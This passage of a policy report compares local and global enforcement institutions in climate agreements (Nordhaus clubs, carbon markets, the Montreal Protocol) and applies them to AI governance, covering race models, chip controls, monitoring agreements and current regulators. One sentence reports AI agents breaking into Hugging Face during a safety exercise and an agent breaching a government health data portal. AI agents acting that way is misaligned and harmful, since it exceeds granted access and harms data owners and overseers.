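Without a tariff, joining costs the United States $11.6 billion more in emission cuts and saves it only $3.4 billion in climate damage. With the tariff, it loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins, by taxing imports from the countries still outside.

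Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and looked for stable clubs at four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates. No region joined without a tariff. Modest tariffs worked well when the carbon price was low, but not when it was high.

| Club's carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% for all the potential gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% for all the potential gains |
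| $50 | 36% | 5% for over 90% of the potential gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. At the costs Nordhaus assumed, the most reliable clubs would therefore cut emissions by at most about a third. Deeper cuts would need cheaper technology or a much harsher penalty.

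The club avoids the second-order free-riding that weakens punishers in the 2013 model, because its members profit from imposing the tariff. It also doesn't need a quorum. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year from being the only member of a club with a 2 per cent tariff. If every other region had joined, the United States would lose $10 billion from the same tariff by staying out, only a little more than the $8.2 billion it would save. A full club would therefore be less stable than the first table suggests.

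These gains depend on outsiders accepting the tariff without retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that governments will amend international trade law to allow the tariff and prohibit retaliation. Such an amendment would need broad international agreement, so although his club needs no quorum for climate policy, it still relies on one for trade policy. He also warns that the proposal could endanger the open trading system, and he presents it as an extended example rather than a treaty ready to sign.

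*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes an arrangement that requires less of most countries. A first tier sets its own carbon price, and countries in a second tier must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. When the first tier raises its price, the second tier's required price also rises, which gives first-tier members more reason to act. In Iverson's model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. That pairing looks unlikely after the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

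### When should local agreements give way to a global one?

*A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) models the sequence recommended in the 2013 paper. In the main simulations, 144 players belong to eight fixed groups of 18 and choose between deep and mild cuts in emissions. Deep cuts always cost a player more than they return, even counting the climate benefits, so only penalties can make them worthwhile.

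In the model, every player who makes deep cuts also supports sanctions against those who don't. A local agreement takes effect when about half of a group supports it, and a global one when about half of all players do. Players tend to copy higher earners in their own group, but 5 per cent of their choices are random.

When players attempted only a global agreement, support never reached half and the sanctions never began. With only local agreements, support in one group sometimes reached a majority by chance, and local sanctions then kept it there. The other groups followed one at a time. Players committed to deep cuts fastest when they started with local agreements and shifted to a global one once about 40 per cent of them were making deep cuts. This more than doubled the rate of commitment compared with using local agreements throughout.

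In the preprint *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation*, Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2020) reported that switching halved the time it took for 80 per cent of countries to commit and doubled total mitigation by year 60. The published version measures time in model steps, so "year 60" shouldn't be read as a forecast.

The timing matters because local sanctions fade out as global ones fade in. The table below applies the published formulas and assumes that local and global sanctions are equally strong. In the committed group, 90 per cent of players make deep cuts, compared with 10 per cent in the hold-out group. Each entry is the sanction on a player who makes mild cuts, as a share of the full sanction.

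| Players worldwide making deep cuts | Committed group, shift at 20% | Committed group, shift at 40% | Hold-out group, shift at 40% | Hold-out group, shift at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 88% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 40% | 14% | 56% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 88% | 88% | 86% | 2% |

If the shift comes too early, committed groups lose most of their local sanctions before the global ones can replace them, and they may become less committed. If it comes too late, hold-out groups face almost no sanctions long after a global agreement could have worked. Even a shift at 40 per cent temporarily weakens sanctions in committed groups to a little under half their full strength.

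Countries might not need to give up local sanctions. Karatayev and colleagues found that pursuing local and global agreements at the same time made little difference to the outcome if failed attempts caused only small losses. Concentrating on one scale at a time helped when the losses were large, for example because failed attempts used up political capital or harmed trade. A government with limited time for negotiation may well face such losses, but the model can't be used to estimate their size.

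Global sanctions mattered more when regions were economic rivals. With only local agreements, some regions in intense competition never committed, because each feared giving its rivals an advantage. Agreements came sooner when support from large emitters carried more weight, and sooner still when those emitters negotiated in groups of two or three. The benefit of negotiating in small groups might disappear if the large emitters were also rivals.

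The model avoids the problem that made the global institution fail in 2013, because its players can't make deep cuts while leaving others to support the sanctions. In the cooperative state that local institutions sustain at a risk of 0.2, 86% of players contribute but only 6% pay for punishment. A global agreement that needed support from half the population could start immediately if all contributors counted as supporters. But if only those who pay for punishment counted, merging would end the local fines without replacing them. So the right time to merge depends on how many members will enforce the new agreement, which may be far fewer than the number cutting their emissions.

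### What happened to the Western Climate Initiative?

The initiative began in 2007 with Arizona, California, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington. Utah, Montana and the Canadian provinces of British Columbia, Manitoba, Ontario and Québec soon joined. Vasconcelos and colleagues say it grew to include Canadian and Mexican members, but the Mexican states were only observers. By the time the 2013 paper appeared, every US state except California had left.

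This history fits their warning about growth, though size was probably not the main cause. Several states had elected leaders who opposed carbon trading, and the US Congress had failed to pass a national scheme that might have kept the states interested.

California and Québec linked their carbon markets in 2014. In a carbon market, a government limits total emissions and requires companies to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. Linking lets companies in one place use allowances from another. Ontario joined the linked market in January 2018 but left that summer after a change of government.

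Washington has since returned. It opened its own market in 2023 and signed a linking agreement with California and Québec on 25 June 2026. The agreement takes effect only when all three governments have met their own legal requirements, according to Mondaq's *Carbon Quarterly*. In September, the Washington Governor's Office announced that Washington had finished its part and that California Governor Gavin Newsom had authorised his state to proceed (*Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps*, 2026). California's regulator and Québec still had rules to change. For now, the joint market covers only California and Québec. The three governments expect to link in 2027.

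Companies pay for these markets, so the markets don't need volunteers. Washington's auctions have raised nearly $5 billion since 2023, according to KNKX's *Washington agrees to join carbon market with California and Quebec* (2026).

The larger market also lets companies make cuts wherever they are cheapest, a benefit that the 2013 model leaves out. Washington's allowances have cost about $60 to $70 over the past year, compared with $28 in the latest auction in California and Québec. After linking, companies in all three places will pay the same price, which officials expect to be lower than Washington's current one. Québec's Cabinet de la ministre de l'Environnement (2026) says in *Le marché du carbone s'élargit* that Québec's carbon cost won't change. Washington's market is smaller, so most of the adjustment could plausibly happen there.

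The initiative can discipline companies but not governments, which are the players in most climate models. Members cannot fine a government that leaves, as Ontario's exit shows. Voters can also end a market. In Washington, 62 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to repeal the state's law, but buyers held back while the outcome was uncertain, and allowances fell below $30.

### The EU's carbon border charge

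The European Union is a much stronger example of a regional institution, because its highest court can fine member governments and enforce rules on companies. Its carbon market has operated for more than 20 years. SteelOrbis' *EU joins Brazil's initiative to promote global development of compliance carbon markets* (2025) credits the market with halving emissions since 2005 in the sectors it covers. Other policies and cheaper renewable energy must account for part of that fall. The EU also has 27 members, so its record is weak evidence about whether groups of four would do better.

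Regional enforcement let companies escape the carbon price by producing elsewhere and exporting to Europe. The EU responded with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Sandy and Horta (2026) explain in *Mercados de carbono fragmentados desafiam liderança do Brasil* that importers pay the carbon cost that a European company would have paid for the same emissions. The charge has applied since January 2026 to imports such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers start buying the certificates for it in 2027, and EU law phases the full charge in gradually.

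The charge gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU price is €70 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With the charge fully phased in, the importer owes €140. If the producer has paid €30 per tonne of emissions at home, the importer owes €80, and the producer's government keeps the other €60.

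Nordhaus doubts that such charges do much to persuade countries to join an agreement. They apply only to the carbon in traded goods, and most emissions come from producing things that are not traded. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, for instance, so a border charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A steelmaker could also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Nordhaus therefore prefers a tariff on all of a non-member's exports, which is easier to administer but does not depend on how much carbon each product contains.

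Responses to the charge have been mixed. Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2025. That year, Türkiye passed a law to create a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium. The timing suggests that the charge encouraged these changes, but both countries had already been planning carbon markets. Sandy and Horta report that Brazil has argued for making countries' rules more alike so that such charges become unnecessary.

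### Carbon-market coalitions without penalties

Brazil is trying to do this through the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which works on common ways to measure, report and verify emissions. Twelve governments, including Brazil, China and the European Union, had endorsed its founding declaration by the start of the 2025 UN climate conference, according to SteelOrbis. The coalition first met in Florence in May 2026. It was open to countries with a nationwide carbon market or carbon tax, the Brussels Times reported in *EU, Brazil, China unite for stricter carbon controls, offsets, and emissions cuts*.

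The coalition has grown since then. Members met in Wuhan in September to adopt a work plan for 2026 to 2030. WRI (2026), a research organisation that attended as an observer, called for more developing countries to take part. 张 and 王 (2026), in *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Indonesia and South Korea joined at the UN climate conference in November. This brought the coalition to 13 members and 34 observers. Five of the governments that had endorsed the 2025 declaration (Armenia, Chile, Mexico, Rwanda and Zambia) had still not joined.

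The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets describes itself as voluntary, and Sandy and Horta report that it plans no taxes or tariffs. It is therefore not a sanctioning institution. Its members also start with very different carbon pricing. Sandy and Horta put the average carbon price at about $68 a tonne in Europe and Central Asia and $4 in Latin America, and Brazil's market is not due to operate until 2030.

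Common measurement could still help make enforcement possible. Sandy and Horta say that earlier attempts at climate clubs failed partly because countries had no reliable way to compare their emissions. Poorer countries also feared that rich ones would use a club to penalise their industries. If coalition members eventually recognised one another's carbon prices and exempted each other from border charges, each member would benefit individually and outsiders would pay a penalty. That would resemble Nordhaus's club, but the members have not agreed to do this.

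Catherine Wolfram, an economist at MIT, worked on a simulation in which 21 countries and the European Union price carbon jointly. Sandy and Horta report that joint pricing would make emission cuts seven times larger and raise an extra $185 billion a year. The simulation does not estimate whether countries would keep to such an agreement.

The November conference produced several other groups working on carbon credits, which companies or governments buy to fund emission cuts elsewhere. Europa Press' *Catorce países firman la Declaración de Antalya para impulsar la inversión privada* lists 14 countries that signed a declaration supporting private investment in credits. Seven of them also belong to the Open Coalition. China, Türkiye and Ethiopia launched a separate initiative with voluntary participation, according to UA.News' *China, Turkey and Ethiopia launch carbon credit initiative*. The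 UN's trade and development body planned a network to connect carbon exchanges, according to WAM's *COP31* (2026), published the day before the network's launch.

These groups overlap and could learn from one another, as Ostrom's argument for polycentric governance would suggest. But the 2013 result is not evidence in their favour, because its local institutions succeed by fining people.

### A global agreement that cannot fine

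The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee of 12 experts, but Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". When a country fails to submit a climate plan or a required report, the committee can talk to the government, help it find support, recommend an action plan or publish a finding. It cannot rule that a plan is too weak or penalise a country for missing its own target.

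The Paris Agreement has never had sanctions, so its record is poor evidence that global sanctions fail. Unlike the global institution in the 2013 model, the Paris committee could not fine anyone even if every country funded it. The committee also cannot respond when a country leaves, as the United States did.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for richer countries and required any country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent of that amount. But a country could avoid this penalty by withdrawing or by refusing a target for the next period. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Nordhaus treats Kyoto as a club with no sanctions, which is fair in practice, though not strictly accurate. When he started his model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, every simulation ended with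 countries acting alone.

In *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Nordhaus argues that both agreements encourage free-riding because they are voluntary. Bernstein and Hoffmann, in *The politics of decarbonization and the catalytic impact of subnational climate experiments* (2018), instead describe Paris as a way to encourage and spread action that cities, states and businesses had already begun, with countries regularly reviewing and strengthening their plans. On this view, fines matter less than building political support for cleaner technology. That may be enough where clean technology is already cheaper, but it gives a country little reason to make cuts that cost it more than they return.

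### Why did the Montreal Protocol work?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that global institutions achieve little. It limits chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects the whole planet from ultraviolet radiation. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

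The Montreal Protocol required its members to ban imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to restrict exports and trade in some products. A country outside the treaty risked losing suppliers and customers. This fits well with Nordhaus's claim, which draws on the economist Scott Barrett's review of environmental treaties, that the few treaties that substantially increased countries' efforts on global public goods all included penalties from outside the problem itself, such as trade restrictions.

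It also had a quorum, but one that worked very differently from the quorum in the 2013 model.

| | Global institution in the 2013 model | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed to begin | 25 punishers in 100 players | 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption |
| If support falls short | Punishers still pay the tax | Members owe nothing under the treaty |
| Can a contributor leave enforcement to others? | Yes, and she earns more | No, the treaty obliges every member to restrict trade |
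| Cost of enforcement once everyone contributes | The full tax | Almost none, because there are no outsiders to ban |

Each difference removes a weakness of the model's global institution. Countries could ratify without the risk of acting alone, and a few large consumers were enough to start the treaty. Members could not benefit from its protection while avoiding the trade ban. The treaty also became cheaper to enforce as it succeeded, whereas the tax in the model never falls.

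Trade restrictions were only one reason to join the treaty. Developing countries had an extra ten years to meet the limits, and from 1991 a fund financed by richer members helped pay their costs. This made joining worthwhile for countries that had done little to cause the damage. The 2013 model has no such transfers.

Carbon dioxide is a much harder problem than CFCs. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost. The health benefits of replacing CFCs were also large enough to give some rich countries a reason to act alone. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, so replacing them costs more and threatens more powerful interests. Nordhaus similarly finds that a modest trade penalty works only when the required cuts are cheap.

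The same approach may suit particular greenhouse gases better than carbon dioxide. In 2016, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners but strongly warm the climate. From 2033, members must ban trade in these gases with countries that have not accepted the Kigali limits.

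## What does the result suggest for AI agreements?

The 2013 model was not built for AI, and nobody seems to have applied its comparison of local and global institutions to AI governance. It gives no direct reason to expect many small AI regulators to do better than one large one. But the model helps sort proposals by whether the harm stays within the group that can sanction it, whether a developer can escape the sanction, and how many parties must fund enforcement before it works. By these tests, a regional enforcer can do a lot about unsafe products but much less about a catastrophe that one developer elsewhere could cause.

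### Models of AI races

The closest work models developers racing to build a powerful AI system. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues, including Francisco Santos, who also co-wrote the 2013 paper, studied a race in which each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them to move faster. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) divides the possible outcomes into three regions. In the first, precautions are best for everyone, and developers adopt them without regulation. In the second, faster development is better for everyone, and developers choose it. Regulation is needed only in the third, where precautions would be better for everyone but more and more developers skip them.

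Fining every developer that skips precautions can therefore lower welfare by holding back useful innovation, and regulators rarely have good data on a technology's risks early on. Group achievement does not capture this harm because it does not measure whether the contributions were worth making.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) cites the 2013 paper, but it too seems to leave open how widely an institution's fines should apply.

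A model of many imitating players is also a doubtful fit for a few developers. A handful of AI companies and governments can plan, negotiate and watch one another instead of copying whoever earns more. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the interaction between AI development and regulation as fundamentally different from problems such as climate change, and calls for purpose-built models. Connections between developers may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe development became much less common under almost all conditions when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The running example can therefore illustrate an argument about AI, but its numbers are not forecasts.

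### Does the harm stay within the group that can sanction it?

Suppose a chatbot gives its users dangerous medical advice. The people at risk in the European Union are those who use it there, and the EU can fine the company that supplies it. EU rules therefore protect them even if no other government acts. This problem is easier than the one in the 2013 model because it has no threshold. Each company that complies makes its own users safer, so partial enforcement still brings some benefit.

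The situation is very different when one developer could cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose the world has ten developers. Each one that ignores the safety rules has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, and those that follow the rules have no chance of causing one. The last column shows what happens if the developers outside the rules take more risks, raising the chance to 15 per cent each.

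| Developers that follow the rules | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the others take more risks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Not applicable |
| 7 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 5% | 15% |
| All 10 | 0% | 0% |

A region that controls seven of the ten developers can enforce its rules perfectly and still face the same 14 per cent risk as everyone else. Its enforcement cuts the risk by almost two-thirds, but nearly all of that gain disappears if investors and researchers move to the other three developers and those developers become more reckless.

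The 2013 threshold is also too low for this case. In the cooperative state that local institutions sustain at a risk of 0.2, 91 per cent of groups reach the threshold, but only about 54 per cent have no defector. If one defector were enough to cause a disaster, almost half of the groups would fail, and their failure would harm the other groups.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a similar objection to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that democracies coordinate regulation and restrict their adversaries' access to chips. A biological weapon designed with an AI model's help would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.

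Smaller incidents have already crossed borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so rules that apply only to finished products would have come too late to prevent it.

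### Can a developer escape by moving or selling elsewhere?

A company cannot escape a rule on products sold in Europe by moving its headquarters. It has to stop selling there, which also protects European users from the product. If the product harms only its users, the company's withdrawal does little damage to the enforcer's main aim, although European users lose any benefits the product offered.

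The market's value to the company still limits the threat of a fine. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and makes a yearly profit of €1 billion in the EU. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would cost it €1.2 billion. It would probably pay once to stay, but it would leave if it expected the same fine every year. The EU would then have little influence over how it trained its next model, and a catastrophe caused by that model could still reach Europe.

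Controls on advanced chips are harder to escape because developers need many chips and only a few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries be barred from importing these chips unless they have certified regulation of frontier AI, the most capable systems. A company that moved to a country without it would lose access to the chips it needs to compete.

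A country that is barred from buying AI chips might still rent computing power over the internet. *Article VI AI chip production monitoring*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, addresses this problem as part of a draft treaty that bans chip sales to countries outside it. Inspectors would monitor the chips in member countries, including those that outsiders rent, and members could ban remote access if monitoring was not enough. Neither measure would affect chips that an outside country already has or can make itself.

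Developers can also escape a rule by waiting until it is withdrawn. A 2023 US order required companies building powerful AI systems to share safety details with the government, but the requirement ended after a change of administration (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Countries may also cheat by signing an agreement while continuing development in secret programmes or through private companies.

### How many parties must pay before enforcement works?

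A regulator with a public budget doesn't depend on voluntary contributions. The EU, for example, can fine AI companies without waiting for a quarter of them to pay for enforcement, so it avoids the problem that makes the global institution fail in the 2013 model.

In the model, defectors never retaliate, but enforcement can still harm the enforcer if the target's government does. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

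An agreement between governments needs someone willing to pay for it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back AI development and pay to monitor each other. If one country secretly advances, the other has a limited time to catch it. The chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−*mw*), where *m* is the intensity of monitoring and *w* is the length of that time.

Let *R* be a country's payoff from an unrestrained race, *C* its payoff from mutual restraint before monitoring costs, and *T* its payoff from breaking out undetected. A country that is caught gets *R*. It will comply if

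*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*))*R* + e^(−*mw*)*T*

which means that monitoring must be at least

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w*

Each country accepts the agreement only if monitoring costs it less than it gains from restraint. If each unit of monitoring costs η, the amount of monitoring, *m*, can be at most (*C* − *R*)/η. If the two countries differ, the one more tempted to cheat relative to its window sets the minimum *m*, and the one less willing to pay sets the maximum.

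Suppose both countries value the race at 0, restraint at 1 and a successful breakout at 4, and a unit of monitoring costs 0.5. They will pay for at most 2 units. If the window is a year, they need only 1.39 units, so an agreement can work. If it is six months, they need 2.77, and no agreement can both deter cheating and be worth its cost. In this example, the window must be at least about eight months for an agreement to work.

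Both countries must pay for monitoring here, so neither can leave it to the other while benefiting from the agreement. This avoids second-order free-riding between them. However, the result shows only that cooperation is possible. Both countries racing ahead is still an equilibrium, as universal defection is in the collective-risk dilemma. A third country could also benefit from their restraint without contributing, or start developing dangerous systems itself.

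Requiring more countries to join makes an agreement harder to start. If each country independently has an 80 per cent chance of joining, an agreement that needs two particular countries has a 64 per cent chance of starting. One that needs five has a 33 per cent chance, and one that needs 20 has about a 1 per cent chance.

An AI agreement might need few enforcers and still have a wide reach, because a small number of countries control most of the supply of advanced chips. These suppliers might be able to deny chips to any country that allowed dangerous development, without waiting for broad support. The 2013 comparison did not include an institution with both a low quorum and a wide reach.

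### Who can fine an AI developer today?

As of early December 2026, the European Commission had the widest power to fine developers among the main arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Power to fine |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with a link to the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
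| White House accord | Companies that signed it | None |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | None |

The EU is using regional powers against some AI dangers that are not regional. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control and biological incidents.

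The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider yet.

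The 2013 model also assumes perfect detection, which doesn't hold here. An open letter described in Uuk's newsletter points out that the EU's most demanding rules rely on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used.

State laws cover a smaller territory than EU law, and New York's penalties are also much smaller. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the largest penalty under the RAISE Act is $3 million, compared with a possible $600 million in the EU. The territorial limit also applies to Illinois's SB 315. A state law can still affect what a company does elsewhere if the company finds it easier to adopt one set of safety practices than to treat customers in each state differently. This only applies to companies that want to do business in the state.

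President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary self-policing. The accord resembles the collective-risk dilemma without institutions, because a company that cuts back on safety saves money and pays no fine. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the text allows for the measures to become law later, which would make them enforceable.

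The US and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that this work had begun and that the two sides also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place. A warning channel could limit the damage from an accident, but neither government can use it to fine a developer or penalise the other.

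### The case for and against one central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed six considerations to compare centralised and fragmented governance, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and other international institutions. They define centralisation as the extent to which a set of AI issues comes under one global institution.

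| Consideration | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Concentrated authority has more influence over states and other organisations |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | A single set of meetings and staff costs less, which helps poorer countries take part |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | A central body takes long to create and may adapt badly |
| Breadth and depth | Several bodies | Strict rules deter countries from joining, and wide membership tends to weaken the rules |
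| Forum shopping | Either | Countries can choose a weaker venue, or leave one that is stuck |
| Policy coordination | Either | One body can prevent conflicting rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves |

The best argument for a single body is that a more powerful institution gets more compliance. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the World Trade Organization, whose rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. A central AI body could also pool scarce technical experts, so that several institutions would not have to compete for them.

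Speed is a strong argument against a global institution. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach cuts of 38 per cent among 125 parties. The later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, which is a long time for a technology that changes as fast as AI. A global institution may therefore be slow to start, as it is in the 2013 model, but because negotiations take a long time rather than because too few participants volunteer to punish.

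Cihon and colleagues expect a central AI body to have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The Montreal Protocol shows that an agreement can have both, and they acknowledge that the ozone and trade regimes gained members and became stricter over time.

They also argue that a fragmented system is harder to break, because all of its institutions would have to fail at once. This argument holds when one institution can take over from another, such as when two bodies can both set testing standards. It doesn't hold when each institution oversees different developers and any one developer could cause a catastrophe, because one weak institution is then enough for the whole system to fail.

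They conclude that a well-designed central body with a manageable set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could block better efforts and be worse than having no central body. They recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralise. This was sensible advice in 2020, though it assumes there will be time to respond to a gap after finding it.

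### Proposals for a single body, a club or a small group

In September 2026, twenty countries asked United Nations members to explore creating one international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems crossed agreed levels of capability. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that the signatories included Canada, Germany and South Africa. The best argument for a single institution is that everyone would have a say over a risk they all face, and no country would be outside its scope. But President Trump rejected global control of AI the same day, and without the United States the institution would lack authority over many of the leading developers.

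Canada is promoting a technology stability board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December he called the board urgent but did not confirm that it would go ahead. If it closely resembled the Financial Stability Board, it would be global but unable to fine anyone, so the 2013 results for a global sanctioning institution would be of little use in predicting whether it would succeed.

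Other researchers want a club that penalises outsiders, as Nordhaus proposed for the climate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whether countries meet international standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Lawfare published a related proposal, Chips for Peace. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

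A club is the best way to deal with a developer that might move or sell elsewhere, because countries gain privately by joining and lose by staying out. It also needs fewer founders than a universal treaty. But a country that can do without the club's chips and customers could continue dangerous development, and exclusion might give it more reason to build its own supply chain. The benefit-sharing in Chips for Peace might persuade countries that want access to AI to join, but probably not one that hopes to lead in AI.

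*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Each could independently verify the other's compliance. Limiting the number of parties is meant to keep the agreement flexible and quick to respond.

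This is the best case for a small group, but it differs from the 2013 model because the group's members seek assurance that nobody anywhere is advancing towards superintelligence. Other countries would have less say over rules that affect them, and the agreement would need some way to act against them if they refused. It also depends on two rivals wanting restraint. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most their relationship allows, partly because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

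*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of enforcement. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for both sides that, once leaders understood this, the fear of conflict might be enough to make them comply. This is like the 2013 model at high risk, where fines add little. But a government that expects to win the race safely would perceive little risk and would not be deterred. The model's 95 per cent success rate at a risk of 0.5 would also be far too low if one failure could kill everyone.

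Supporters of polycentric AI governance have a better case for less extreme risks. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that overlapping jurisdictions can try different rules and find good ones sooner, and that spreading power makes capture by a single interest harder. These are proposals for future research, not test results. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines collectively governed AI resources, recommends nested institutions in which each larger one supplies what the smaller ones inside it lack. It identifies graduated sanctions as the least developed part of existing arrangements.

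Even the modest US–China warning channel would need this kind of nesting. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.
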